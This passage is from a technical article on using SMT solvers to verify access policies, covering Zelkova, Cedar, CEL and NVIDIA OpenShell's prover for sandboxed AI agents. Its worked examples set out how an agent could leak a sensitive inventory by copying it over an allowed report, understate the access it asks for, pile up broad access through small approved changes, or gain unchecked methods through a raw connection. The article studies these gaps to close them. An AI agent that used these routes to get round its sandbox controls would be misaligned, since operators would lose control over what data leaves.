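Wildcards are the hardest part. For simple patterns, Zelkova tests the start, end and contents of a string, so cs2\*/Exam\* becomes "starts with cs2 and contains /Exam". For ab\*bc, it tests that the string starts with ab and ends with bc, but it must also exclude abc explicitly. That string passes both tests without matching the pattern, because the two ends overlap on the letter b. These tests are not enough for patterns with three or more wildcards. For a\*b\*c\*d, they would establish that the string contains a b and a c, but not that the b comes first.

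Zelkova uses regular expressions for these patterns, a standard notation in which ".\*" means any run of characters. A program can convert a regular expression into a finite automaton, which reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, some of which count as a match. To find a string that matches one pattern but not another, the program runs both automata side by side and looks for a pair of states where the first matches and the second doesn't. The search ends even though there are infinitely many strings, because there are only finitely many pairs of states. This is the same kind of reachability calculation as in the inventory case, with characters instead of actions.

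The automata can be very large, and Backes and colleagues note that wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 both failed to determine whether any string matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. (None does, because the first pattern is the second with an extra b required right after the a.) Backes and colleagues wrote an extension of Z3 for such cases. They run all three solvers in parallel and use the first answer.

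### The containment query

An operator who sets a maximum policy wants to know whether a candidate policy, perhaps one that an agent has proposed, stays within it. Write Candidate(x) for "the candidate allows request x", and Maximum(x) likewise. Containment means that for every x, if Candidate(x) is true then Maximum(x) is true. The opposite is that some request breaks the rule, so the solver searches for an x such that:

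Candidate(x) ∧ ¬Maximum(x)

If no x satisfies this, the candidate is contained in the maximum. If some x does, it is a witness.

Suppose an agent works on a website whose code is in the repository "site", owned by the organisation "acme" on GitHub. The operator's maximum allows GET requests, which only read, on /repos/acme/site/\*\*. The agent proposes a policy that allows GET on /repos/acme/\*\*. Here \*\* stands for any run of characters, including slashes. The agent and the host are the same in both policies, so two variables are enough, the method *m* and the path *r*:

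Candidate: *m* = GET ∧ *r* matches /repos/acme/.\*

Maximum: *m* = GET ∧ *r* matches /repos/acme/site/.\*

A request falls outside the maximum if its method is not GET or its path does not match. The query is therefore:

*m* = GET ∧ *r* matches /repos/acme/.\* ∧ (*m* ≠ GET ∨ *r* does not match /repos/acme/site/.\*)

The option *m* ≠ GET contradicts the start of the formula, so the solver drops it. It now needs a path that begins with /repos/acme/ and does not begin with /repos/acme/site/. One solution is:

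GET /repos/acme/payroll

The reviewer can see at once that the proposal would let the agent read every repository acme owns, including payroll, if its credentials reach that far. A solver doesn't select for realistic names, so it might equally return the bare path /repos/acme/, or /repos/acme/site without a final slash. The maximum excludes the second path under this reading of \*\*. If the operator wanted to include it, the witness is evidence of a mistake in the maximum.

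The way to fix the proposal is to narrow the permission itself to GET on /repos/acme/site/\*\*. If a rule denying /repos/acme/payroll and everything under it were added instead, the query would return another repository, such as /repos/acme/billing, and would keep doing so after each new denial. With the narrowed permission, the solver needs a path that both matches and does not match the same pattern, so it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no witness exists for any path of any length. A narrower candidate, such as GET on /repos/acme/site/issues/\*\*, passes too. If the candidate also allowed POST, which writes, the option *m* ≠ GET could be satisfied again, and POST /repos/acme/site/issues would be a witness.

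Running the query in both directions gives the full relation between two policies.

| Candidate ∧ ¬Maximum | Maximum ∧ ¬Candidate | The candidate is |
|---|---|---|
| No witness | No witness | equivalent |
| No witness | Witness | less permissive |
| Witness | No witness | more permissive |
| Witness | Witness | incomparable |

The proof treats a path as text, so it holds for the real server only if the enforcing component first converts paths such as /repos/acme/site/../payroll to a standard form, as Tether does. NVIDIA's policy prover runs this kind of containment query on sandbox policies.

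### Zelkova and cloud permissions

Zelkova's basic operation is the containment query, and users can state most other properties as policies to compare against. Suppose the university wants files in its storage to be readable only from its own network. It writes a boundary policy with two allow rules, one for reading from that network and one for every action other than reading. A policy is contained in this boundary exactly when it allows no reads from outside the network, which is the property the university wants. Users can also reverse the query and check that a policy contains a lower bound, which establishes that the policy still grants the permissions somebody needs. Amazon's threat-detection service does this when a customer signs up.

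AWS has built ready-made checks into several products. For example, the web console for its storage service labels each storage area "Public" or "Not Public" based on a Zelkova check. Amazon's security team also scans internal accounts and automatically opens a ticket for the owner of any resource that fails a check.

Zelkova is sound, so a proof of containment covers every request in the model. It returns "unknown" when it meets a construct it can't handle or the solvers run out of time. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete, so it may report a violation that no real request could cause. The version that Backes and colleagues describe returned only the verdict, and they listed returning a concrete example request as future work. Without one, a user who sees "more permissive" has to find the offending request by hand and can't easily tell whether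 the alarm is false.

### Cedar, a language restricted for analysis

Zelkova had to work with the existing AWS policy language. AWS designed Cedar, a newer language, so that a solver could always analyse it. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that permit or forbid an action by a principal on a resource, with optional conditions. Cedar denies actions by default, and a forbid rule overrides any permit rule. The language has no general loops or side effects, and it multiplies integers only by constants. Before analysis, a validator checks each rule against a schema, which describes the kinds of users, resources and attributes in the application. The translation into SMT depends on this check.

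The hardest feature to keep was group membership. Cedar lets teams belong to other teams, but no team can belong to itself through a chain of memberships. Without that rule, a solver can satisfy the condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" and report a false alarm. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a given policy refers to only finitely many teams and users, so it is enough to impose the rule on each of those. This keeps the formula decidable, whereas a rule beginning with "for all teams" would take it outside the class the solver can always decide.

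The result is an analysis that is complete as well as sound, so every reported violation corresponds to a possible request. Cutler and colleagues proved this on paper, and Torlak has since proved it in Lean. Her work also converts the solver's raw answer into a usable witness. In her example, a policy lets all users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and the analysis looks for any request that it allows. The solver's answer includes a course category that contains itself. This was harmless to the formula but is impossible in Cedar, so the conversion step removes the loop and returns a clean case in which Alice takes the course "Lean 101". Torlak counts about 500 person-hours of work on the proofs. With those in place, she modelled and verified five analyses in one working day:

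- whether a policy denies every request
- whether it allows every request
- whether one policy is contained in another
- whether two policies are equivalent
- whether two policies are disjoint, with no request that both allow

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates the equivalence check on a photo-sharing application. The original rule lets people view photos they own and any PNG or JPEG that isn't private. A developer splits this into three simpler rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view PNGs and JPEGs, and nobody may view private photos. The comparison shows that the new set is less permissive. The forbid rule overrides the owners' permission, so they can no longer view their own private photos. Replacing the forbid rule with an "unless private" condition on the second rule makes the two versions equivalent.

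The same toolkit looks for redundancy and conflict inside one policy. A permit rule is redundant if another permit rule allows everything it allows, which can be checked with a containment query between the two. A permit rule is useless if its conditions contradict each other or if a forbid rule blocks everything it allows. These problems are often signs of a typing error. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight published example applications and found likely mistakes in three.

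AWS claims that the proof ensures results that "exactly match how your policies will behave in production", which slightly overstates what was proved. Torlak's proof covers the version written in Lean and assumes that the solver is correct. The production service is a separate Rust program, which Amazon tests daily against the Lean version on random inputs. This is good practice, and Cutler and colleagues report that such testing and related checks on Cedar's core had found nearly two dozen bugs, but it doesn't prove that the two versions always agree. The analysis also assumes that the application supplies data on every user and resource the policy mentions.

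According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, which can happen when data is missing. Ignoring a permit rule is cautious, but ignoring a forbid rule may let through a request that the rule was meant to block, if another rule permits it. The validator prevents most such errors and the symbolic analysis models the rest, so a proof accounts for them as long as its assumptions about the data hold.

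Cedar is now also used to control what agents may do. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service that checks every tool call against Cedar rules at a gateway outside the agent. Customers can write the rules themselves or have the system generate them from plain-language descriptions. Before deployment, a solver looks for rules that would allow everything, deny everything, or have no effect. These checks can catch mistakes a language model might make when it translates a sentence into code. But a generated rule that gave the agent access to one repository too many would pass all three checks. To catch that mistake, the operator needs to define the most access the agent should have and compare the rule with it.

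### Google's framework for CEL

The Common Expression Language (CEL) is Google's small language for writing conditions, such as whether a request arrives within a permitted time. A CEL program is a single expression, and the language is not Turing-complete, according to the *cel java* documentation. In August 2026 Google released a framework that translates CEL into formulas for the Z3 solver. Google says it did so because AI agents write and revise policies, and an agent may adjust a policy until it passes the existing tests but still handles other inputs incorrectly.

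The framework supports three kinds of question. An equivalence check tests whether two expressions always give the same result. In Google's example, an agent tidying a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production leaves out a pair of brackets. Because CEL applies "and" before "or", the new rule allows port 443 everywhere, and the witness is a request to port 443 outside production. A validity check tests whether an expression is true for every input, as in the example with port 81.

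An invariant check takes a list of assumptions and a list of assertions, and searches for an input where all the assumptions hold and an assertion fails. Google's example is a policy for admitting software to a cluster of machines. The assumptions are that the requester is not an administrator and has no approval, and the assertion is that the policy refuses the request. The invariant fails because an earlier rule admits any privileged software into production without checking either condition. An operator can also express containment this way, by assuming that the candidate policy allows a request and asserting that the maximum policy allows it too. Checking for redundant rules requires no special feature, since a rule is redundant if the policy is equivalent without it.

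CEL lets developers add their own functions, and the solver may have no definition of what they do. Its analysis could then rely on behaviour that the real function never has and report a bug that doesn't exist. When a finding depends on such a function, the framework marks it "Inconclusive". Google says that every reported violation is therefore real and reproducible, although its announcement cites no machine-checked proof of the translation like the one for Cedar.

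For nested data, such as lists of lists, the framework searches only to a depth the user sets. This is bounded verification, so it can't rule out violations in deeper structures. Without further argument, Google's promise of "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" doesn't extend to those structures.

| | Zelkova | Cedar analysis | CEL framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
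| Containment | Yes | Yes | As an invariant |
| Redundancy | By comparing policies with and without a rule | Built in | By comparing expressions |
| Conflict | By comparison with a boundary policy | Built in | As an invariant |
| Witness | Verdict only, in the published design | Request and supporting data | Concrete input |
| When there is no verdict | Unsupported construct or solver timeout | Solver timeout | Unknown function |
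| Basis for trusting the translation | Published formal encoding | Proof in Lean, plus testing | Google's description |

### A solver that checks one tool call

A system can call an SMT solver at run time without proving anything about the policy as a whole. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes such a system and tests it on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy document on matters such as cancellations and compensation. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent.

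The system intercepts each tool call the agent plans. GPT-4o reads the conversation and fills in the values that the rules mention, such as the time of the booking. The system combines these values with a formula for the airline's policy and the statement that the policy permits this call, then passes the resulting formula to the solver Z3. If the formula is satisfiable, the call goes ahead. If it is unsatisfiable, the system blocks the call and sends the agent the conflicting rules. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

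"Satisfiable" is the good result here, whereas in the containment query it means that the solver has found a violation. In a containment query, the solver searches over all possible requests, so "unsatisfiable" means that none of them violates the policy. Here the request is fixed, and the solver checks only whether it is consistent with the rules. An ordinary program could often do this with a few "if" statements. The result applies only to that request, so blocking one improper cancellation doesn't show whether the next would be blocked.

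The checker reduced the share of the agent's write calls (those that change something, such as a booking) that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct write calls. Overall success improved only slightly. Winston and colleagues ran each task four times and measured how often all the runs succeeded. As the number of runs went from one to four, this success rate fell by 26% with the checker and by 40% without it, so the agent was more consistent with the checker.

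These gains are modest for a method that uses a theorem prover, and the reason probably lies in what reaches the solver. GPT-4o may misread the conversation, and the formula may not say what the policy document says. Winston and colleagues tried four ways of producing the formula:

1. A language model wrote it directly, and the output was full of syntax errors and undefined symbols.
2. The model repaired its own errors using Z3's messages. The code ran, but at 50 to 60 lines it left out many essential rules.
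3. An AWS tool for translating documents into logic produced about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge put its coverage at around 95%, but many rules were still too loose.
4. They added their own instructions to the AWS tool and corrected the result by hand.

One of the loose rules concerned cancellations within 24 hours of booking. The tool had written it as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancellation is allowed". This formula doesn't restrict older bookings, so the solver could set "allowed" to true for one, and the call went through. People take "allowed within 24 hours" to also mean "not allowed after that, unless another rule applies", but a formula has to state this explicitly.

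A single-action proof would have exposed the gap before any customer made a request. One can leave the booking's age open in the same formula and have the solver search for a permitted cancellation of a booking that is older than 24 hours and meets none of the other grounds. The solver would find one immediately. Winston and colleagues instead found such gaps partly by running the benchmark and repairing the rules that failed. Since they measured the results on the same benchmark, the figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. They are a first indication at best, because they cover only 50 tasks from one domain and a model that was no longer new.

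*The Verifier Tax* reports a similar trade-off with two smaller models on airline and retail tasks. Run-time checks intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but the agent seldom went on to complete the task safely.

### A correct proof and a leak in two steps

For the single-action proof in the inventory case, the solver searches for an upload whose source path begins with /work/scratch/ and is also /work/servers.csv. No path can meet both conditions, so the query is unsatisfiable, but the agent can still copy the inventory over report.txt and upload that.

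A containment proof doesn't help if the operator's maximum grants the same permissions, because the candidate then equals the maximum and both allow the leak. But suppose a multi-step proof shows that the agent can't reach a bad state under the maximum. If the candidate is contained in the maximum in every state, the agent can't reach a bad state under the candidate either, because the maximum allows every step the candidate allows. This holds even if the operator replaces one candidate with another halfway through the task, as long as each is contained in the maximum. An operator could therefore do the difficult multi-step proof once, for the maximum, and use quick containment queries for every later change. The multi-step proof is still necessary because no query about single actions can establish that the maximum is safe.

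The company could try to include an action's history in the request. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that most real policies depend on the causal context behind an action as well as the action itself. In Cedar, the context could include a field called *tainted* to mark files that hold inventory data, and a forbid rule could block every upload where the field is true. A solver could easily prove that the policy allows no tainted upload. But the proof treats *tainted* as an ordinary variable, and another program has to set it correctly. If that program misses the copy in step 2, *tainted* will be false for the upload in step 3, and the policy will correctly allow the upload given that value.

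## NVIDIA's policy prover for sandboxed agents

OpenShell needs containment checks because an agent can propose changes to its own policy, and someone must decide whether to accept them. According to a design proposal in the OpenShell repository, reviewers need to know what authority each change grants without having to read raw configuration files or rely on the agent's explanation. A confused or compromised agent may understate what it is requesting. The policy prover compares the policies themselves, so the agent's explanation cannot affect the result.

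### How an agent proposes a rule

OpenShell has a gateway, which manages many sandboxes, and a supervisor inside each sandbox. According to NVIDIA, the gateway stores the policies and sends updates to the supervisors. The supervisor starts before the agent, launches it as a restricted process and routes its ordinary network traffic through a proxy. For every connection, the proxy can check the program, the host and the port. If it can also read the traffic, it can apply rules to each request's method and path.

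The supervisor fixes the file and process restrictions when the sandbox starts, so changing them requires a new sandbox. Network rules can change while the agent is working. The agent can propose additions to these rules, such as access to another host, but it can't ask to read another directory.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* guide describes the procedure, which is off by default. Suppose the agent uses gh, GitHub's command-line program, to update a documentation file, and the policy has no rule for this.

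1. The proxy refuses the request and returns the program, host, port, method and path, along with directions for proposing a change.
2. The agent reads the current policy and submits a rule, for example that gh may send PUT requests to /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/\*\*.
3. The gateway stores the proposal. A developer outside the sandbox approves it, or rejects it with a reason such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only."
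4. After an approval, the supervisor loads the rule without a restart and the agent retries its request. After a rejection, the agent can use the reason to draft a narrower rule.

OpenShell can also draft proposals itself from its records of denied requests. If it has samples of those requests, it can write a rule for particular methods and paths. Otherwise it proposes access to the whole host and port, so a proposal can be very broad even when the agent has no bad intent.

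In the guide, a developer makes every decision. The design proposal would let the gateway approve some changes automatically, and the prover would determine which ones qualify.

### What counts as a finding

In the proposed design, the gateway merges the new rule into the current policy and runs the prover on both the current and merged policies. It keeps only the findings that are new in the merged policy.

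The prover works from the policy, the credentials attached to the sandbox, and a registry of what each program can do. It needs the registry because a rule that lets /usr/bin/git reach a host doesn't show that git can upload as well as download. The credentials matter because a request that is harmless without a login may be destructive with one. A mistake in the registry or the credentials can make the result wrong even if the solver works perfectly. For example, if the registry lists a program as read-only when it can also write, the prover will miss every write the program makes possible.

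The design has four types of finding:

- **link_local_reach:** a program can reach a special range of addresses where cloud platforms run metadata services. Some of these services hand out credentials, which would bypass OpenShell's own handling of them.
- **l7_bypass_credentialed:** a program whose traffic the proxy can't interpret, such as git or ssh, gains access to a host where the sandbox has a credential.
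- **credential_reach_expansion:** a program gains access with a credential to a host and port it couldn't reach before.
- **capability_expansion:** a program that already had such access gains a new HTTP method.

An agent might already be allowed to use curl, a general-purpose program for sending web requests, to read from GitHub with a credential. If it asks to write as well, the reviewer sees "PUT on api.github.com:443 via /usr/bin/curl". The prover doesn't rate the danger because it has no information about the agent's job. A write to GitHub is normal in a job that publishes software but suspicious in one that should only read. The gateway could approve a change automatically only if there were no new findings and the sandbox had opted in. Any new finding would go to a person or a reviewing agent.

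These types leave two large gaps if we take their definitions literally. In the earlier containment example, an agent with GET access to acme's "site" repository asked for GET access to all of acme's repositories, including payroll. The program, host and method stay the same, so none of the four findings applies, and the change could qualify for automatic approval.

The other gap concerns hosts where the sandbox has no credential. An agent might ask to send POST requests to a public file-sharing site that needs no login, which is probably the easiest way to send the inventory out of the company. This request would produce no finding, because only *link_local_reach* can apply without a credential, and it covers only the special addresses. The design proposal describes the four finding types as initial and mentions new destinations among the things reviewers need to know about, so a finding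 for every new host would fit the design. The gap over paths is harder to close with named categories, because a path can become broader in endlessly many ways, but a containment query covers them all.

### A raw connection in place of GET access

Above all, the containment query must distinguish between two layers of network access. Layer 4 (L4) carries bytes to a host and port. Layer 7 (L7) is the exchange between applications, such as an HTTP request with a method and a path. For inspected L7 access, the proxy reads each request before passing it on. For raw L4 access, it checks the program, host and port, then passes on whatever the program sends.

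Suppose curl is allowed to send GET requests to acme's "site" repository, and a proposal would replace that access with a raw connection to the same host. The table shows both rules and a request that only the new one permits.

| | Current rule | Proposed rule | Possible witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | /usr/bin/curl | /usr/bin/curl | /usr/bin/curl |
| Host | api.github.com | api.github.com | api.github.com |
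| Port | 443 | 443 | 443 |
| Layer | REST | any | REST |
| Method | GET | any | DELETE |
| Path | /repos/acme/site/\*\* | any | /repos/acme/site |

These six rows are also the variables in a draft of the prover, *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (2026), by OpenShell code contributor zredlined. The layer can be L4, REST (HTTP requests that the proxy inspects) or WebSocket (a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages).

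The program, host and port are the same in both rules, so a witness must satisfy:

*layer* ≠ REST ∨ *method* ≠ GET ∨ *path* does not match /repos/acme/site/.\*

The proposed rule restricts none of these three variables, so the solver can satisfy any of the options. Setting the method to DELETE and the path to /repos/acme/site gives the witness in the table. On GitHub, that request deletes the repository if the credential sent with it allows deletion.

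The proxy doesn't read requests sent over a raw connection, so it can't reject a DELETE, even if a proposal describes the connection as "for GET requests only". The formula must describe what the proxy enforces, so it has to leave the method and path open. If it restricted the method to GET, the solver would miss the DELETE.

In zredlined's encoding, L4 access includes every REST and WebSocket action on the same host and port. But even a policy that allowed every HTTP method on every path would not include L4 access, because a program could use a raw connection for something other than HTTP. The witness would then be the L4 connection. The draft also separately checks for raw access to any host where the sandbox has a credential.

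Raw connections also make a policy harder to tighten. When the policy changes, OpenShell closes inspected HTTP connections so that the new rules apply to the next request. But NVIDIA describes raw streams as "connection-scoped", which suggests a stream stays open under the decision made when it began. If so, a proof about the new policy wouldn't cover streams the agent opened under the old one.

### The maximum policy and the reach budget

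An operator can stop such changes by setting a maximum policy. zredlined's plan for the draft, *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, gives companies another reason to want one, since agents are only one source of new permissions. Users edit policies, reviewers approve changes, and attaching a service provider's credentials can add network access. A containment query on the combined policy covers all of these.

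The plan lists test cases in which a proposal should exceed the maximum. In one, the maximum lets gh use api.github.com, but the proposal covers \*.github.com. In another, the proposal widens a rule for /usr/bin/gh to /usr/bin/\*, which would give every program in that directory the same access. The prover turns these patterns into regular expressions for the solver Z3, much as Zelkova does with AWS policies.

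A proposal can stay within the maximum and still be much too broad for the task. Suppose the policy stops gh from reading issue 123 in a repository, and the agent asks for access to every path on the host. If the maximum allows that, the containment query returns no witness, even though the agent only needed to read that issue.

The plan considers a stricter query, in which the solver looks for anything the change allows beyond the request that OpenShell denied. This works for an exact rule but rejects every generalisation. If the agent asked for all issues in the repository, the solver would return issue 124, and the agent would have to come back for each issue in turn. To avoid this, zredlined proposes a budget for how much reach a change may add. One version allows:

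- one new endpoint (a host and port) and one program per update
- only the host and method of the denied request
- the exact path, or a wildcard for one part of it
- no wildcard that covers several levels of a path, and none in the program's name

For the request about issue 123, a rule for `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues/*` fits this budget if the operator has enabled one-part wildcards. A rule for `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/**` exceeds it, as does a rule that adds POST. The prover could then suggest a narrower path for the agent's next proposal.

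The June draft uses scores instead of fixed limits. The solver first checks whether the change adds anything to the current policy. If it does, the prover scores the addition by its type. An exact rule scores low, and wildcards score higher. Replacing inspected access with a raw connection also scores high, because the operator loses all control over methods and paths. The scores depend on the form of the rule rather than the number of requests it allows, because both /issues/\* and /repos/\*\* match infinitely many strings.

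A low score therefore means that a rule is narrow, but a narrow rule can still be dangerous. For example, a rule allowing only the exact request DELETE /repos/acme/site would score the same as any other exact rule. An agent could also stay within the budget on every proposal and still accumulate broad access, because the prover measures each proposal against a policy that includes all the changes approved so far. Automatic approval therefore needs both the budget and the maximum, which limits the total access because it stays the same however many small changes the gateway approves.

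### What the June draft refused to approve

The plan described an action with twelve variables, and the draft modelled six of them. The other six cover query parameters (the part of a web address after the question mark), GraphQL (a language for requesting data from a service) and MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to use tools). The draft also leaves out deny rules, IP ranges and some settings for credentials and encryption. If a policy uses any of these features, the prover returns "Unsupported", and the gateway must not approve the change automatically.

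The refusal is necessary because an incomplete model can make a containment proof false. If the model makes the *maximum* look broader than it is, the solver may miss an action that exceeds the real maximum. Making the proposed policy look broader than it is causes a false alarm at worst.

The following cases are adapted from the plan. In each, a prover that ignored the feature would probably accept a proposal that exceeds the maximum.

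| Feature | Maximum | Proposal | What happens if the prover ignores the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rules | Everything except POST on /admin/\*\* | POST on /admin/settings | The maximum appears to allow everything |
| Query parameters | GET /search/issues?org=NVIDIA | GET /search/issues | The two rules look identical |
| GraphQL | Queries, which only read | The mutation createIssue, which writes | Both usually arrive as a POST to the same path |
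| MCP tools | GitHub tools whose names start with get_ | create_pull_request | The tool's name is not in the method or path |
| IP ranges | 10.0.5.0/24 | 10.0.0.0/8 | A range 65,536 times as large looks the same |

Agents can't put most of these features into their own proposals, since the interface NVIDIA describes accepts only L4 endpoints and rules for REST methods and paths. But operators may well use them in the maximum, where an omission is most dangerous. Deny rules are probably the most serious omission, because "everything except" is a natural way to write a limit.

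Reviewers of the draft found a mistake of the same kind in a feature that it did model. They noted that read-only access to a WebSocket should not imply permission to send text through it. If it did, a maximum that allowed only reading would appear to contain a proposal that also allowed sending. The solver could not have caught this mistake because the formula itself was wrong. The contributor corrected it before sharing the next version. The draft had 64 passing tests but no end-to-end tests, and it lacks a machine-checked proof of the translation like Cedar's. The contributor concluded that the method works for the modelled features, which is a reasonable conclusion about feasibility, and marked the code as not ready to merge.

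Some of this work has since reached the product. NVIDIA now presents containment within an operator's boundary as a feature of the prover and includes access that service providers contribute. The supervisor can enforce rules on GraphQL and MCP traffic. MCP enforcement appears to be new since June, when the plan had only a placeholder for MCP rules because OpenShell had not yet defined them.

A supervisor can enforce a rule that the prover doesn't model, so enforcement of these features doesn't show that the prover covers them. NVIDIA promises proofs only for "modeled permissions" and doesn't list them on its product page, so there is no confirmation that the prover now handles any of the five features in the table. Operators who depend on one of them can use the plan's test cases to submit a proposal that should exceed the maximum and see whether the prover returns a witness, a refusal or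 a false proof.

Host names create a different problem. The solver treats a name only as text, but whoever controls the name chooses the address it resolves to, so a proof that a program can reach only files.example.com doesn't establish which machine will answer. OpenShell deals with part of this at run time by blocking a connection if the name resolves to a private address, until a developer explicitly allows that address.

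The proof also depends on the supervisor enforcing the policy correctly. NVIDIA (2026) describes a larger platform in which a second system, Sentry, monitors agents and enforces rules from separate hardware. Sentry could catch some failures of the supervisor, but it wouldn't correct a mistake in the prover's formula.

### Queries that join permissions into a path

In his September 2026 account of what NVIDIA learned, Watson treats permission changes by long-running agents as a new case of a problem AWS had already faced with policies for its computing, identity and storage services. He starts with a containment query and then extends the encoding to a full OpenShell policy. He calls further expert queries "just more formulas".

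The containment query concerns single actions, as do the four types of finding and the reach budget. A formula can also join several permissions into a path. The first version of the prover, which zredlined (2026) submitted in March, had one query of each kind:

- "Can the agent write despite read-only intent?" concerns a single action. The prover looks for a write that gets around a read-only rule, for example because a program or credential can do more than the rule suggests.
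- "Can data leave this sandbox?" concerns a path. The prover joins a file that the agent can read to a channel through which it can send data.

In April, OpenShell (2026) replaced this Python prototype with a Rust version and kept both questions. In March, any finding made the whole policy fail, although a team could list known paths as accepted risks.

The path query would detect the leak in the inventory case without analyzing the copy over report.txt, because it assumes that the agent can send anything it reads through any channel it can write to.

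That assumption also makes the query fail for most useful sandboxes. A coding agent that reads a repository and pushes its changes to GitHub has the same kind of path. The company in the inventory example wants the agent to upload its status report, so it would probably accept the path to api.github.com as a known risk. If it accepted the risk for the whole channel, the prover would no longer warn about the inventory.

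The four newer findings don't replace this query, because none of them involves reading a file. In OpenShell, file permissions stay fixed while the agent works, so each new way to send data opens a path from every file the agent can already read. A path query that reported only new paths would therefore raise a finding for every new destination that can receive data. This would close the gap for hosts without credentials, but it would also send many more proposals to reviewers.

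ShoreGuard, a third-party tool, has its own set of four ready-made queries, which its *Policy Prover* guide calls templates:

| Template | Question | Kind of query |
|---|---|---|
| can_exfiltrate | Can data go to a destination that is not on the approved list? | Single action |
| unrestricted_egress | Does any rule allow every address on an unlimited range of ports? | Single rule |
| binary_bypass | Can a program outside the approved list run? | Single action |
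| write_despite_readonly | Can any write succeed although the root directory is read-only? | Single action |

The published question for *can_exfiltrate* is only about the destination, although the name suggests a path query. In the inventory case, the policy would pass because api.github.com is on the approved list. The wording of *unrestricted_egress* has a similar gap, since two rules that each allowed half of all addresses would together allow every address, though neither would match the description alone.

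OpenShell's path query flags both the honest status report and the inventory, while *can_exfiltrate* flags neither. The two cases differ in what report.txt contains, but ShoreGuard's solver doesn't model run-time state, and none of the six variables in OpenShell's containment query describes a file's contents.

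## Proofs about sequences of actions

The company in the inventory case can repair its policy with information-flow labels, which mark how sensitive or trusted data is and follow the data when an action copies or combines it. This repair requires a multi-step proof that the labels stay correct through every sequence of actions.

### Labels for the inventory

This example needs only two labels, Public and the higher label Sensitive. Every file has a label, and so does the agent's memory. At the start, servers.csv is Sensitive and everything else is Public. The company keeps its three rules and adds the condition that the agent may upload a file only if the file's label is Public. The labels change according to a simplified version of the rules that Sistla and colleagues use in Tether.

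| Action | Where data may go | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | From the file into the memory | The memory takes the higher of its own label and the file's |
| Write a file | From the memory into the file | The file takes the higher of its own label and the memory's |
| Copy one file over another | From the first file into the second | The second file takes the first file's label |
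| Upload a file | From the file to the outside host | No label changes |

The policy allows the upload in step 1 because report.txt is Public. The copy in step 2 makes the report Sensitive, so the policy denies step 3. Copying through a temporary file doesn't help the agent, because each copy passes the label on. Reading the inventory and typing it into the report doesn't help either, because reading makes the agent's memory Sensitive and writing passes that label to the file.

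The agent can still upload the honest status report. It can't write to status.txt, which is outside the scratch directory, so that file stays Public. Copying status.txt over report.txt makes the report Public again, even if the agent has read the inventory. But if the agent reads the inventory and then writes a report itself, the policy blocks the upload, even if the text is harmless.

### Three ways to cover every sequence

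Model checking computes all the reachable states and inspects each one. The earlier hand calculation, which reached all eight states, was a small example. When we repeat it for the repaired policy, the first two digits also serve as the labels of the report and the memory. From 000, one action leads to 100 or 010, and a second can also reach 110. A third reaches no new states, so the calculation ends with four states, none of which ends in 1. The repaired policy is therefore safe in this model, but the model has only one report file. A real agent can create any number of files, and each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states.

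Bounded verification covers only sequences up to a chosen length *k*. One way to do it is to give an SMT solver a separate copy of the state for each step:

Π(S₀, *a*₁) = allow ∧ S₁ = δ(S₀, *a*₁) ∧ … ∧ Π(Sₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ) = allow ∧ Sₖ = δ(Sₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ) ∧ (S₁ is bad ∨ … ∨ Sₖ is bad)

A solution is a witness with all its actions filled in. If there is no solution for any length up to *k*, no leak exists within *k* actions, but a longer sequence may still produce one. In the eight-state model, a bound of seven would give a complete proof, because the shortest route to a state never visits any state twice. Larger models seldom have a bound that is both sufficient and small enough to use.

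Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example whose result depends heavily on the bound. An agent has to strip a report of its private fields, look up Alice's address, and send her the result once, with a reviewer's approval. The search explores the possible calls and results, and a Lean proof shows it finds exactly the states the model can reach within the bound. With a bound of four or five events, it finds no violation but also no successful delivery, so the tool returns "vacuous" rather than "safe". At six events, a delivery becomes possible and the result is "bounded safe". Shivakumar and colleagues then raised the limit on sends from one to two, and a search to eight events found a second approved send. A search to six would have missed it, because one delivery takes six events and the second send needs its own approval.

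Induction covers sequences of any length and any number of files. It requires an invariant, a statement I about the state that meets three conditions:

- I holds in S₀.
- If I holds in S and Π(S, *a*) = allow, then I holds in δ(S, *a*).
- If I holds in S, then S is not bad.

The second condition involves only one action, but it must hold from every state that satisfies I, including states that no sequence can reach. Induction therefore turns a question about sequences into a question about one action from an arbitrary state. A person can often answer that question by hand, and a solver or proof assistant can answer it too, but the difficult part is finding I. Like R′ in the earlier definition of soundness, the set of states that satisfy I contains the starting state and is closed under allowed actions.

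### The proof for the inventory

The obvious candidate is the property itself, "api.github.com holds no inventory data". It is true in every reachable state, but it fails the second condition. Take a state in which report.txt holds the inventory and has the label Public. The outside host has received nothing yet, so the candidate holds. The policy allows the upload, though, and the next state is bad. No sequence of actions leads to this state, but the candidate does nothing to exclude it. A stronger invariant does:

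1. Every file that holds inventory data is Sensitive, and so is the memory if it holds any.
2. api.github.com holds no inventory data.

Both parts are true at the start, because only servers.csv holds the data and it is Sensitive. Now suppose both parts are true and the agent takes one more allowed action.

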